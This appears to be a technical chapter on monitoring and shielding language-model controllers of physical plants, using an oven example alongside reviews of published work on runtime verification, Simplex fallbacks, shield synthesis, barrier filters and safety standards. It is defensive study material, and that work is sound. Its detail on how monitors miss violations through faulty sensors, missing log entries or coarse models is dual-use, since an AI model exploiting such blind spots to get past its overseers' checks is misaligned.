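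Wang, Wei and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, which predicts violations from the margins of signal temporal logic. They argue that one alarm threshold can't suit both a speed and a distance, whereas a probability always runs from 0 to 1. This is a real advantage, but neither method consistently warned earlier. At its strictest published threshold, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at $\theta = 0.3$ in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, we can't tell which is better.

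The household experiment did use a language model, GPT-4o mini, in simulated tasks. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent at $\theta = 0.9$ cut unsafe runs to 2.6% but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%, so the monitor apparently stopped more than four fifths of the tasks that would have ended well. When the monitor warned the model at the same threshold instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks, so the model evidently responded well to many of the warnings.

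These probabilities carry no statistical guarantee. The paper's analysis requires 185 to 1,016 runs in driving and 530 to about 100,000 in household tasks for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with the 30 used. The runs also have to contain the relevant mistakes. If 30 recorded oven runs include no wrong "off" below 140 °C, they provide the chain with no data on what happens after that mistake.

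ProbGuard normally computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, which suits a household task that ends but not an oven that runs indefinitely. If the oven has a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step, its chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps is 37%, and over an unlimited run it is zero. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm however safe the oven was at that moment. It should compute the probability over a fixed number of steps, such as the next ten, which the method also allows.

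### Monitors for agents that use software tools

Most recent work that applies temporal logic to language models concerns agents that call software tools, for instance to issue refunds or send email, rather than agents that control physical plants. Rejecting a refund leaves the account unchanged, but an oven keeps cooling while a program rejects a command.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. Agent-C uses a small formal language for rules such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order." When the model proposes a call, the Z3 solver tests whether the run so far, with that call added, can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. With open models, it can go back and regenerate only the faulty part.

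Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 70% of runs on simulated airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 71.3%. With Agent-C, both reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks. The 100% largely follows from the design, because Agent-C stops any call that breaks an encoded rule from reaching a tool. Agent-C also raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds with one open model. If it finds no permitted call within its limit, it makes a harmless one that only records an error. The oven has no such harmless call, because its heater is either on or off at every step.

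Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, so an alarm also shows which of the two failed. For the oven, the assumption could be that the thermometer delivers readings, and the guarantee that the heater responds to them. On customer-service tasks, the contracts raised the share of forbidden requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled safely from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests stayed about the same (91% without contracts, 90% with them). The program started from software made by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

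For rules that use "eventually" without a deadline, their program waits until the session ends and then counts every unmet obligation as a failure. A continuously running plant has no end of session, so its rules still need deadlines.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recorded attacks against agents. Their five rules require approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection and 71.8% in another, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The first collection contains no approvals, so the rules flag every risky action there, which a keyword list could also do.

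They also wrote rules with time limits. One of these, much like the oven's switching alarm, allows at most two operations of a device in six hours. They could test these rules only on logs they had written themselves, because none of the recorded collections has timestamps.

### When the monitor's information is wrong

A monitor can fail because a sensor is wrong, an event is missing, or its model of the plant omits something important.

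The program can use the margin to allow for a small sensor error. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.3 degrees, it should accept only margins above 0.3 as safe and report a certain violation only below −0.3. In the trace, 135.4 °C is still safely above the limit and 134.1 °C is a certain violation. Anything from 134.7 to 135.3 °C would be uncertain.

A thermometer that comes loose and reads 30 degrees low needs a different check. The program can compare each reading with the one the oven equation predicts from the previous reading and the heater's state. The two differ by about 30 degrees when the thermometer comes loose, but by only 0.3 degrees from the next step on, because the equation fits the shifted readings almost as well as the true ones. The alarm therefore has to stay on until someone inspects the oven. A second thermometer would reveal the fault at any time.

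When events are missing from the log, the monitor sometimes can't determine whether a rule was violated. Suppose the log doesn't show whether the heater was on at 138.2 °C. If it was on, the two-step countdown started again at 136.8 °C, and if it was off, the oven has violated the rule. The monitor has to keep both possibilities, and a cautious design would treat "possibly violated" as an alarm. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds answers for cases like this, such as "unknown, but the monitor will never see a violation". The oven equation can sometimes recover the missing event. With the heater on, the reading after 138.2 °C would have been 138.8 °C, so the actual reading of 136.8 °C shows that the heater was off.

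A missing record is more dangerous when it leaves no gap in the log. If the log drops the whole step at 138.2 °C and the monitor counts records instead of time, the alarm comes one step late, at 135.4 °C. Timestamps prevent this. Kekatos and colleagues want every agent log to contain twelve fields, including timestamps, the approval behind an action, and the state before and after it.

A monitor's categories can also be too coarse or wrong. If ProbGuard described the oven only as "below 140 °C, heater off", it would predict the same risk at 139.9 °C, where the limit is four steps away, as at 135.1 °C, where the next step crosses it. The remedy is to split the state, for example at 137.8 °C, and to check the predicted risks against what happens in new runs. Each split requires more recorded runs.

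Kekatos and colleagues found a more mundane error of this type. Their program recognized approvals by keywords, and the keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. They then labeled 54 tool names by hand and found that the program had classified 47 exactly right. This check is quick and worth doing before trusting any alarm.

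A monitor that predicts with an equation can be wrong if the equation is wrong. At 135.4 °C with the heater off, the next reading is certain to be below 135 °C, according to the oven equation, so a predictive monitor can report "violated" one step early. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) likewise bases its answers on the continuations that a model of the system allows, and it also rejects any run that is impossible under the model. If an oven reading doesn't fit the equation, then the thermometer, the heater or the equation is at fault, and the monitor's predictions are unreliable until someone finds out which.

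## Overriding unsafe commands and falling back to a simple controller

A schema check accepts a "1" at 170 °C. The coded relay in the oven study took over only after malformed output, so it would not have stopped a model from overheating the oven with correctly formatted output. A monitor can raise an alarm, but that doesn't turn the heater off. To prevent the violation, a program has to check each command against the state of the plant before the command takes effect, and it needs a safe command to send instead.

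### A trusted controller in reserve

The usual way to override unsafe commands is the *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An untrusted controller normally runs the plant. A switch monitors the plant and selects between that controller and a fallback simple enough to verify. Only the fallback and the switch need a proof, so an engineer can replace the language model without redoing the proof.

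The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on large general-purpose models and stresses that the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback can't complete the aircraft's mission. It is a fixed maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

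The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can meet the safety requirement from that state onward. Some states are safe but not recoverable. For example, an aircraft in a steep dive 50 meters above the ground hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer pull up in time. Since a sampled switch decides only once per step, it has to hand control to the fallback whenever the untrusted command could make the plant unrecoverable before the next decision.

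Suppose the example oven's heater responds to commands one step late. At 164.8 °C with the heater on, the oven is within its limit of 165 °C, but it will reach 165.2 °C at the next step even if the fallback commands "off" immediately. With the heater on, the highest recoverable temperature is about 164.6 °C. The switch therefore has to reject "on" at any reading above 164.2 °C, while "off" can still keep the oven within its limit.

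A fallback also has to suit the plant. Stopping is safe for many robots, but turning the heater off is not safe for an oven that must stay above 135 °C. The fallback may also have to recover quickly. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing design methods for backup controllers ignore real-time deadlines for recovery. From 130 °C, the example oven needs eight steps of heating to get back above 135 °C, which is too slow if the product spoils after five.

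Physical faults can invalidate the proof because they change the plant. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, gives this as the reason for extending the original design. If the oven's heater jams on, the fallback's "off" command has no effect, so the oven needs a separate device that cuts the power. If the heating element ages until it adds only 1.3 degrees per step, the oven can't get above 130 °C, so no controller can meet the lower limit.

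Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. The method accepts a new command only if the fallback can supply a plan that keeps the plant safe afterwards. If the check fails, the plant follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used it to prove that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft would not collide, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

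### A shield for the oven

If the heater responds immediately, every temperature from 135 to 165 °C is recoverable. Heating takes the oven from 135 to 135.65 °C, and cooling takes it from 165 to 163.35 °C. Checking each command one step ahead is therefore enough. A *shield* is a component that does this and replaces only the commands that fail.

"Off" is safe if the oven will still be at 135 °C or above at the next step, and "on" is safe if it will still be at 165 °C or below:

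$$0.99\,T \ge 135 \iff T \ge 136.36\ldots \qquad\qquad 0.99\,T + 2 \le 165 \iff T \le 164.64\ldots$$

Rounded inward to a tenth of a degree, this means that the shield permits "off" at 136.4 °C or above and "on" at 164.6 °C or below. If the model outputs the forbidden command, the shield sends the other one. There are three cases:

| Temperature now (°C) | Permitted commands | Temperature at the next step (°C) |
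|---|---|---|
| 135 to just below 136.4 | On | 135.65 to 137.04 |
| 136.4 to 164.6 | On and off | 135.04 to 164.95 |
| Just above 164.6 to 165 | Off | 162.95 to 163.35 |

In every case, an oven that starts the step between 135 and 165 °C also ends it in that range. By induction, it stays there forever, so the range is an invariant set. At least one command is permitted at every temperature, so the shield can always send a permitted command.

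This proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model answers at random, repeats one mistake, issues commands that would overheat the oven, or answers late. In direct control without a shield, a delay of three steps was enough to break the requirement. The shield, however, checks each command against the current reading, even if the model based that command on an older one. If no answer arrives, the program can repeat the last command, which the shield also checks.

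The proof does assume an accurate thermometer, and even rounding to a tenth of a degree slightly breaks it. A reading of 136.4 can mean 136.35 °C, which cools to 134.99 °C. Suppose the reading $y$, including rounding, can be wrong by up to 1 °C. The shield then has to allow for the worst true temperature:

$$0.99\,(y-1) \ge 135 \;\Rightarrow\; y \ge 137.4 \qquad\qquad 0.99\,(y+1) + 2 \le 165 \;\Rightarrow\; y \le 163.6$$

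Even with these tighter limits, the shield never overrides a model that follows the relay rule correctly, because the rule calls for "off" only above 140 °C and "on" only below 160 °C. Larger errors move the limits closer together. Once the error can exceed about 14 degrees, neither command is certain to be safe at some readings.

An unexpected sensor fault is worse. If the thermometer comes loose and reads 30 degrees low, the shield forces the heater on until the reading reaches 137.4 °C, by which point the oven is actually at 167.4 °C. The shield itself would cause the violation, and it would override any model that detected the fault and commanded the heater off.

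Keeping the oven safe also doesn't ensure that it stays near its 150 °C target. Suppose the model always outputs "off" and the thermometer is accurate. The shield turns the heater on whenever the oven is below 136.4 °C and accepts "off" otherwise, so the temperature stays between 135 and about 137 °C, which is safe but well below the target. The shield has to override the model on about two steps out of three, and these overrides provide all the heating.

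If this model starts with a cold oven, the shield heats it to 136.4 °C in about 104 steps and then lets it hover there. The oven never reaches the inner band from 140 to 160 °C, so the liveness part of the requirement fails. A simple remedy is to have the coded relay run the warm-up and hand over to the model once the measured temperature reaches 150 °C. The oven then meets the whole requirement whatever the model does, although it may spend all day at 136 °C after the handover.

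### Finding a shield by solving a game

We could derive the oven's shield by hand because the plant has one temperature and two commands. For more complicated requirements, a program can construct the shield through *shield synthesis*, which treats control as a game against the environment. At each step, the environment can make any move the plant model allows, such as a gust of wind, and the controller chooses a command. The controller wins if the requirement holds forever.

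For a safety requirement, the program starts with all safe states and removes any state where every command could lead outside the set. This may leave other states without a command that is sure to stay in the set, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The shield permits exactly the commands that are sure to keep the plant in this set.

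Suppose the environment can open an oven's door, which takes away up to 1 degree per step. At 135 °C with the heater on and the door open, the oven cools to 134.65 °C. The program therefore removes temperatures below 135.35 °C in the first round, below 135.71 °C in the second and below 136.07 °C in the third. After about 60 rounds, no temperatures are left, because the environment can leave the door open and the oven then settles at 100 °C even with the heater on.

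No shield can solve that problem, so the engineer has to restrict the environment. If the door never stays open for more than three steps and then stays shut for at least two, the controller can guarantee safety from 136.07 °C. The shield has to forbid "off" below 138.1 °C whenever the door could open, since someone might open it just as the oven starts to cool. The guarantee holds only if people close the door in time and keep it shut for long enough.

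### SafeTap: a shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, KR 2026) applies shield synthesis to a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in English. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) translates each command into an action for the robot. The model must always produce a valid action, even for a command like "Let's dance like a kangaroo." The shield then accepts or replaces the action.

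An action is a string of 17 bits. Eight bits specify which feet touch the ground now and next, two select the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop), four set a speed from 0 to 15, and one bit each controls turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the environment: terrain type, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot. This gives about 131,000 possible actions and a million possible environments. Both numbers are large but finite, so a program can solve the game.

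The rules are written in temporal logic, extended to compare numbers stored in groups of bits. Examples include "always, if the terrain is slippery, speed is at most 3" and "always, if the slope is above 8, the gait is not gallop". Other rules forbid jumping when the battery is low and require the robot to slow down after moving at high speed. Rules can also restrict the environment, for example by limiting how much the slope changes in one step.

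A program called ShieldBit constructs a *Mealy machine* from these rules, an automaton that produces an output on every transition. At each step, the machine reads the environment bits and the proposed action. If the action keeps it in a safe state, it passes the action on. Otherwise it calculates a permitted replacement. Its state records the relevant history, which allows rules such as forcing a stop when the robot has been slipping for several steps. The game is solved before the robot moves, so during operation the machine mostly looks up table entries.

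Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each. Each scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, with random changes in terrain, slope and obstacles. They compared human commands with those of a second language model acting as a planner. They also tested a version in which another model explained each correction to the planner.

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
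|---|---|---|
| Human | 495 | 0 |
| Model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Model planner with explanations | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, there was about one violation per scenario. With it there were none, as the proof predicts, so the result mainly shows that the program implements the shield correctly, not that the rules prevent falls. The paper counts instability events for the unshielded robots under odd commands but doesn't give the same count with the shield, which would have been a useful test of the rules themselves.

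The odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", produced 123 violations without the shield and none with it. The shield intervened about 7% of the time, and the average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if every intervention cut the speed level from 15 to 0, changing 7% of the actions would lower the average by only about one level, not 3.9. Perhaps the robot took time to speed up again after each correction, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

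The intervention rate is also puzzling. The paper describes the shield as changing an action only when necessary, but 7% of 160,000 steps is about 11,000 interventions, compared with 123 violations. The paper may have counted a violation that lasted many steps only once. Otherwise, the shield intervened far more often than that description suggests.

In runs ten times as long, explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17. The planner never saw the formal rules, so it apparently learned from statements such as "the terrain is slippery and galloping could cause instability". Safety didn't depend on this learning, since the shield checked every action.

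The paper reports 0.095 milliseconds per step for the shield, which is plausible for a table lookup, but only 3.6 milliseconds for language-model inference. A call to a large commercial model normally takes much longer, and at 50 Hz a one-second call would last 50 control steps. The 3.6-millisecond figure might average one translation over many steps, but the paper doesn't explain it. Without an explanation, it isn't evidence that a language model can keep up with the control loop.

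The guarantee covers only the discretized model. If a camera classifies ice as flat ground, the shield will allow a speed of 15 on it. Rodríguez and Sánchez acknowledge that moving to a physical robot will require handling sensor noise, contact between feet and ground, and discretization errors.

### Filters for continuous motion

A robot arm's commands are usually continuous, so a filter can slightly change an unsafe command instead of replacing it. A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

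$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, the plant may approach it quickly. Close to it, the plant has to slow down, and at the boundary it may not go any further. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the original.

An oven with adjustable heater power $u$, from 0 to 1, shows the effect. Let $h = 165 - T$, and allow each step to use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The oven equation then gives

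$$u \le 8.25 - 0.045\,T$$

The filter does not change the command at temperatures up to 161.1 °C. At 163 °C it limits the power to 91.5%. At 165 °C the limit is 82.5%, which is just enough to hold that temperature. If the model continuously outputs a full-power command, the oven approaches 165 °C but never exceeds it.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an English instruction into robot movements. Their program maps the free space around a robot arm and computes a barrier function that is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and positive between them. It applies the barrier condition to points all over the arm and to any object in its grip. On the physical arm, the model was queried 10 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second, so the filter could react to a moving obstacle before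 the model did.

In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, because collisions had been causing some tasks to fail. The remaining collisions are consistent with the theory, which assumes that the map contains every obstacle and that the arm accurately follows the commanded velocity. In the simulation, some obstacles were out of view, some objects slipped in the gripper, and contact with the simulator's simplified shapes disrupted the arm's motion.

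A *reachability filter* directly computes the set of states from which no command can prevent a failure in the worst case. The original controller runs unchanged until the plant reaches the edge of this set, when the filter applies the command that best steers the plant away from it. This interferes as little as possible, but the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) needed a grid of about 5 million points for a robot described only by its position and heading.

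Borquez also shows that a filter can fail by switching too late. His simulated robot moves at a constant 0.3 meters per second and can steer but not stop. In theory, the filter can wait until the robot reaches the edge of the doomed set, but the program decides only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In 0.4 seconds the robot travels 12 cm, which can take it well past the edge. When the filter waited until the edge, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe, depending on the interval.

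The remedy is to add to the set every state from which the robot could enter it within one interval. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. The paper gives a proof of safety for this version, so there should have been no failures. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to the escape controller, whose guarantee assumes that it can adjust the steering continuously. In the oven, we avoided this problem by deriving the limits from the sampled equation.

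A safety check can also compute reachability forwards in time. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), one model interprets images from a four-legged robot's camera, and another proposes actions for that robot and for a small car without a camera. For each robot, a program calculates every position it could reach in the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for disturbances. The program approves the action only if all these positions are clear of obstacles and the other robot, and lie inside a corridor known to be passable.

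The program approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 decision cycles, including 56.4% of those in a clear office and none at the top of a stairwell. The stairwell contained no obstacle, so a collision check alone would have let the robot drive down the stairs. The corridor rule prevented this. The program also discards any command more than 1.5 or 2 seconds old, depending on the scenario, because the scene may have changed.

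These figures are weaker evidence about the language models than the number of cycles suggests. The cycles cover only 65 seconds, and Dwedar and colleagues allow 1.2 seconds for one pass through the models and the check. If the models handled one scene at a time, they produced at most about 54 new proposals. Dwedar and colleagues didn't measure the actual delay. They also didn't run the robots without the check, so we don't know how many of the rejected proposals would have caused an accident.

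### When a shield gets in the way

A shield can make a system safer but also keep it from finishing its task. On tasks that varied the object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. The model often kept reaching for something that the filter blocked it from touching. In the clear office, Dwedar and colleagues' check withheld motion in 43.6% of cycles, even though the system never rated the situation as unsafe.

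Sometimes the limits are too strict, and calculating them from the plant equation is better than adding a generous margin. An oven shield that forbade "off" below 145 °C would override even a perfect relay on every cycle. But a more accurate limit is not enough when the model has no plan for getting around an obstacle.

*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead by computing a safe path before applying a barrier filter to the immediate command. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guides the robot back to its task after an override, and reports fewer collisions and more successful tasks than an earlier filter. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraints while the model generates its actions. It avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed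 81.62% of tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues used the same benchmark but changed how it counts collisions and successes, so their results aren't directly comparable.

SafeTap takes another approach and tells the untrusted controller about corrections to its commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does something similar for perception. It also describes an earlier design in which the fallback sends information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

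Rules can also conflict. Suppose the oven's heater must not switch more than once every 13 steps, to reduce wear. If the model turns it off at 145 °C, the oven reaches 135.1 °C after seven steps. The temperature rule now requires "on", but the switching rule forbids it for another six steps. Checking the two rules separately can't resolve this, because "off" should not have been permitted at 145 °C.

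The solution is to construct one shield from both rules. Thirteen steps of cooling must not take the oven below 135 °C, and 13 steps of heating must not take it above 165 °C:

$$0.99^{13}\,T \ge 135 \;\Rightarrow\; T \ge 153.9 \qquad\qquad 200 - 0.99^{13}(200 - T) \le 165 \;\Rightarrow\; T \le 160.1$$

The shield lets the heater switch off only at 153.9 °C or above and on only at 160.1 °C or below. It also has to switch the heater before continued heating or cooling would break a limit, though a correct relay never triggers the shield.

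If no shield can satisfy all the rules, synthesis reveals this before operation, and someone has to decide which rule matters more. Barrier filters often include such a ranking. Wilkinson and colleagues make collision avoidance a strict constraint and path following a goal, so the filter may depart from the model's path to avoid a collision. The filter can still fail during operation, because a fast obstacle may leave the arm with no safe movement within its speed limit.

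The third problem is repeated switching. When the model always outputs "off", the one-step shield turns the heater on and off about once every three steps. This wears out the heater, and in other plants it could cause instability. To prevent this, the fallback can keep control for longer, either for a fixed dwell time or until the plant is well inside its safe range. If the coded relay takes over at the first override and returns control at 150 °C, the heater cycles only about once every 35 steps with the same model, and the oven moves between roughly 135 and 150 °C.

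When the model regains control, its prompt has to contain what the heater did, not the command that was rejected. The same applies after an operator's override.

Handing control back to a faulty model also lets it repeat its mistake. For the oven, a correct model never triggers the shield if the thermometer and the plant equation are accurate, so even one override is a sign that something is wrong. After a few overrides, the coded relay should keep control until an engineer has found the cause.

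## Keeping the evidence valid and meeting safety standards

After the engineer fixes the cause of the overrides, perhaps by rewording the prompt, only some of the earlier proofs and tests still apply to the oven. Knowing which ones saves a lot of work.

### Which checks to repeat

| What changes | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, including fine-tuning or compression | Every recorded answer and response time | All 4,002 queries, the model check and the timing tests |
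| Prompt wording | The same, and the reference rule if the meaning changed | The author's review of the formal rule, then the steps above |
| Decoding settings, parser or retries | Every recorded answer | All queries and the model check |
| Serving software, processor or batch size | Answers where "0" and "1" scored almost equally, and response times | All queries and timing tests on the new setup |
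| Sensor range, rounding or accuracy | The list of possible prompts and the shield's margin for error | Queries for new readings, the model check and the shield's limits |
| Heater or insulation wear | The plant equation and every proof that uses it | Measurement of the oven, then the model check, delay limit and shield's limits |

A worn heater doesn't affect the language model's answers, so the engineer can keep the recorded table. But the engineer has to measure the oven again and redo everything calculated from the oven's equation: the model check, the delay limit and the shield's limits. A new version of the language model invalidates the table but doesn't affect the oven's equation or the shield's proof.

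Sensor changes are easy to overlook. If someone fits a thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree, the number of possible prompts rises to 40,002, and querying them all takes 11 hours. Rounding the readings to a tenth before they enter the prompt avoids the increase.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, treats compressing a model as a modification that needs a risk analysis. It also includes compilers, libraries and hardware in the safety analysis, so it gives no support for skipping the checks after a minor software update. The full text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

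### A model on the premises or at a provider

A model stored on the factory's own computer stays the same until someone changes it. The engineer can record a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, for the weights, the prompt and the serving software. If any hash differs at start-up, the program runs the coded relay instead of the model.

A hosted model cannot be checked this way. Its provider can update it under the same name, move it to different hardware or retire it. Fixed version numbers, where the provider offers them, may keep the weights unchanged but not the serving software.

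The factory can look for changes only by checking the model's answers. For the oven, a program could repeat all 4,002 queries every night and switch to the coded relay if any answer differs from the table. For a larger set of prompts, it could repeat a random sample. If a change affects 1% of prompts, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including an affected one. In both cases, the oven may run on a changed model for most of a day before the program detects the change.

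*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, names latency as one of two critical issues with closed-source models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends asking suppliers whether a product can run on the premises or without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

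### Integrity levels and 34 years of testing

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, engineers identify what could cause harm, decide how much to reduce each risk, and give each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures.

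Suppose an engineer wants to demonstrate such a rate by testing alone. If dangerous failures occur at random with a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

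This is the earlier $3/n$ sampling bound with hours in place of prompts.

| Level | Fewer than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free test hours | Years with one oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

One failure during the SIL 1 test raises the required test time to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. A hundred identical ovens would complete the original 300,000 hours in about four months, but any change to the model or prompt restarts the count. If the factory has one oven and replaces its model every year, a year of testing without a dangerous failure shows only that such failures occur less than once in about 2,900 hours.

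Testing in a simulator is faster than testing in real time. With 40-second steps, 300,000 hours correspond to 27 million answers. A model that answers once per second would produce these in 312 days, or sooner if several copies run in parallel. However, the result holds only for the conditions that the simulator generates.

A constant failure rate poorly describes a language model's mistakes. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from *systematic* ones, which have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. If a model misreads a certain kind of operator's note and leaves the heater on, its failure rate depends on how common such notes are in the factory. The standard therefore prescribes development methods as well as failure-rate targets, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

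### Moving the safety claim to a smaller part

The oven shield from the previous section makes two comparisons per step, and its proof holds for any commands from the model. The remaining risk is mostly that a physical part fails, so the failure estimate doesn't include the language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thermometer fails dangerously twice in a million hours, the shield's processor 0.5 times and the heater switch once. The total is 3.5 dangerous failures in a million hours, within the SIL 1 limit of ten.

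A separate cut-out that disconnects the heater at, say, 163 °C shortens the test from 34 years to about four months. If the cut-out fails at most once in every 100 times it has to act, the rest of the loop can trigger it up to once in 1,000 hours and the oven still meets the SIL 1 rate. Showing that the loop stays within that limit takes about 3,000 hours of operation without triggering the cut-out. Multiplying the cut-out's failure probability by the trigger rate is valid only if the cut-out and the rest of the loop fail independently, so the cut-out needs its own sensor.

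The carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, has formal rules for dividing a safety requirement in this way. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes how engineers can divide a strict requirement among independent, dissimilar parts with lower grades. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies a similar idea to an AI component with a grade D function, pairing it with a verified safe state and a simple monitor that engineers verify to a lower grade, such as B. This seems optimistic, because a grade B monitor can share a grade D requirement only if the AI component is independent of it and also reaches grade B. If the AI component can't reach grade B, the monitor has to meet grade D alone.

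The shield relies on accurate sensors and an accurate plant equation. The previous section showed a loose thermometer causing the shield itself to overheat the oven. A small error in the equation can also make the shield permit an unsafe command. If the insulation ages until the oven loses 1.1% of its temperature per step instead of 1%, an "off" command that the shield permits at 136.4 °C takes the oven to 134.9 °C, below its lower limit.

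Engineers deal with uncertainty in the equation by proving the shield for a range of ovens. Suppose the oven loses between 0.8 and 1.2% per step and the heater adds between 1.8 and 2.1 degrees. The shield's limits then have to satisfy the worst case on each side:

$$0.988\,T \ge 135 \;\Rightarrow\; T \ge 136.7 \qquad\qquad 0.992\,T + 2.1 \le 165 \;\Rightarrow\; T \le 164.2$$

Even the weakest heater in this range warms the leakiest oven from 135 °C to 135.18 °C, so the proof still holds if the thermometer is accurate. The new limits barely restrict the model. A program can also average the gains and losses in the log over many steps to warn when the oven is about to leave the assumed range.

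The usual remedy for a faulty thermometer is redundancy. With two thermometers, a program can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, so one loose thermometer does no harm. Three identical thermometers on one bracket could still come loose together, which is why TR 5469 lists diversity of sensing among its measures. A cut-out with a different kind of sensor and no software protects against a fault that all three thermometers share.

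The shield still depends on these assumptions, but they are much easier to test than a language model's behavior. For example, a technician can calibrate a thermometer in an afternoon.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI in safety functions

According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report offers an example of a classification by how close the AI is to the safety function. Applied to the oven, the usage levels look like this:

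| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the oven |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A model decides when to cut the power |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions | A model searches the cut-out's data for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A model writes or tests the shield's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model runs the heater, and the cut-out acts if the oven gets too hot |
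| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A model on a separate computer writes the shift report |

A second scale classifies the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. At every usage level except D, nobody knew of sufficient methods for Class III when the report came out in 2024. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall into Class II or III.

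A language model in Class III would therefore have no recognized route to approval even at level C, where it isn't part of the safety function. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The oven with a cut-out fits this example because the cut-out could fail each additional time the oven overheats.

The shield's proof holds no matter how often the model is wrong, so an engineer could argue that the model belongs at level D, as long as it can't alter the shield's program or slow the shield's processor. An assessor might reply that frequent overrides wear out the heater switch, which the shield needs. Handing control to the coded relay after a few overrides would answer much of that objection.

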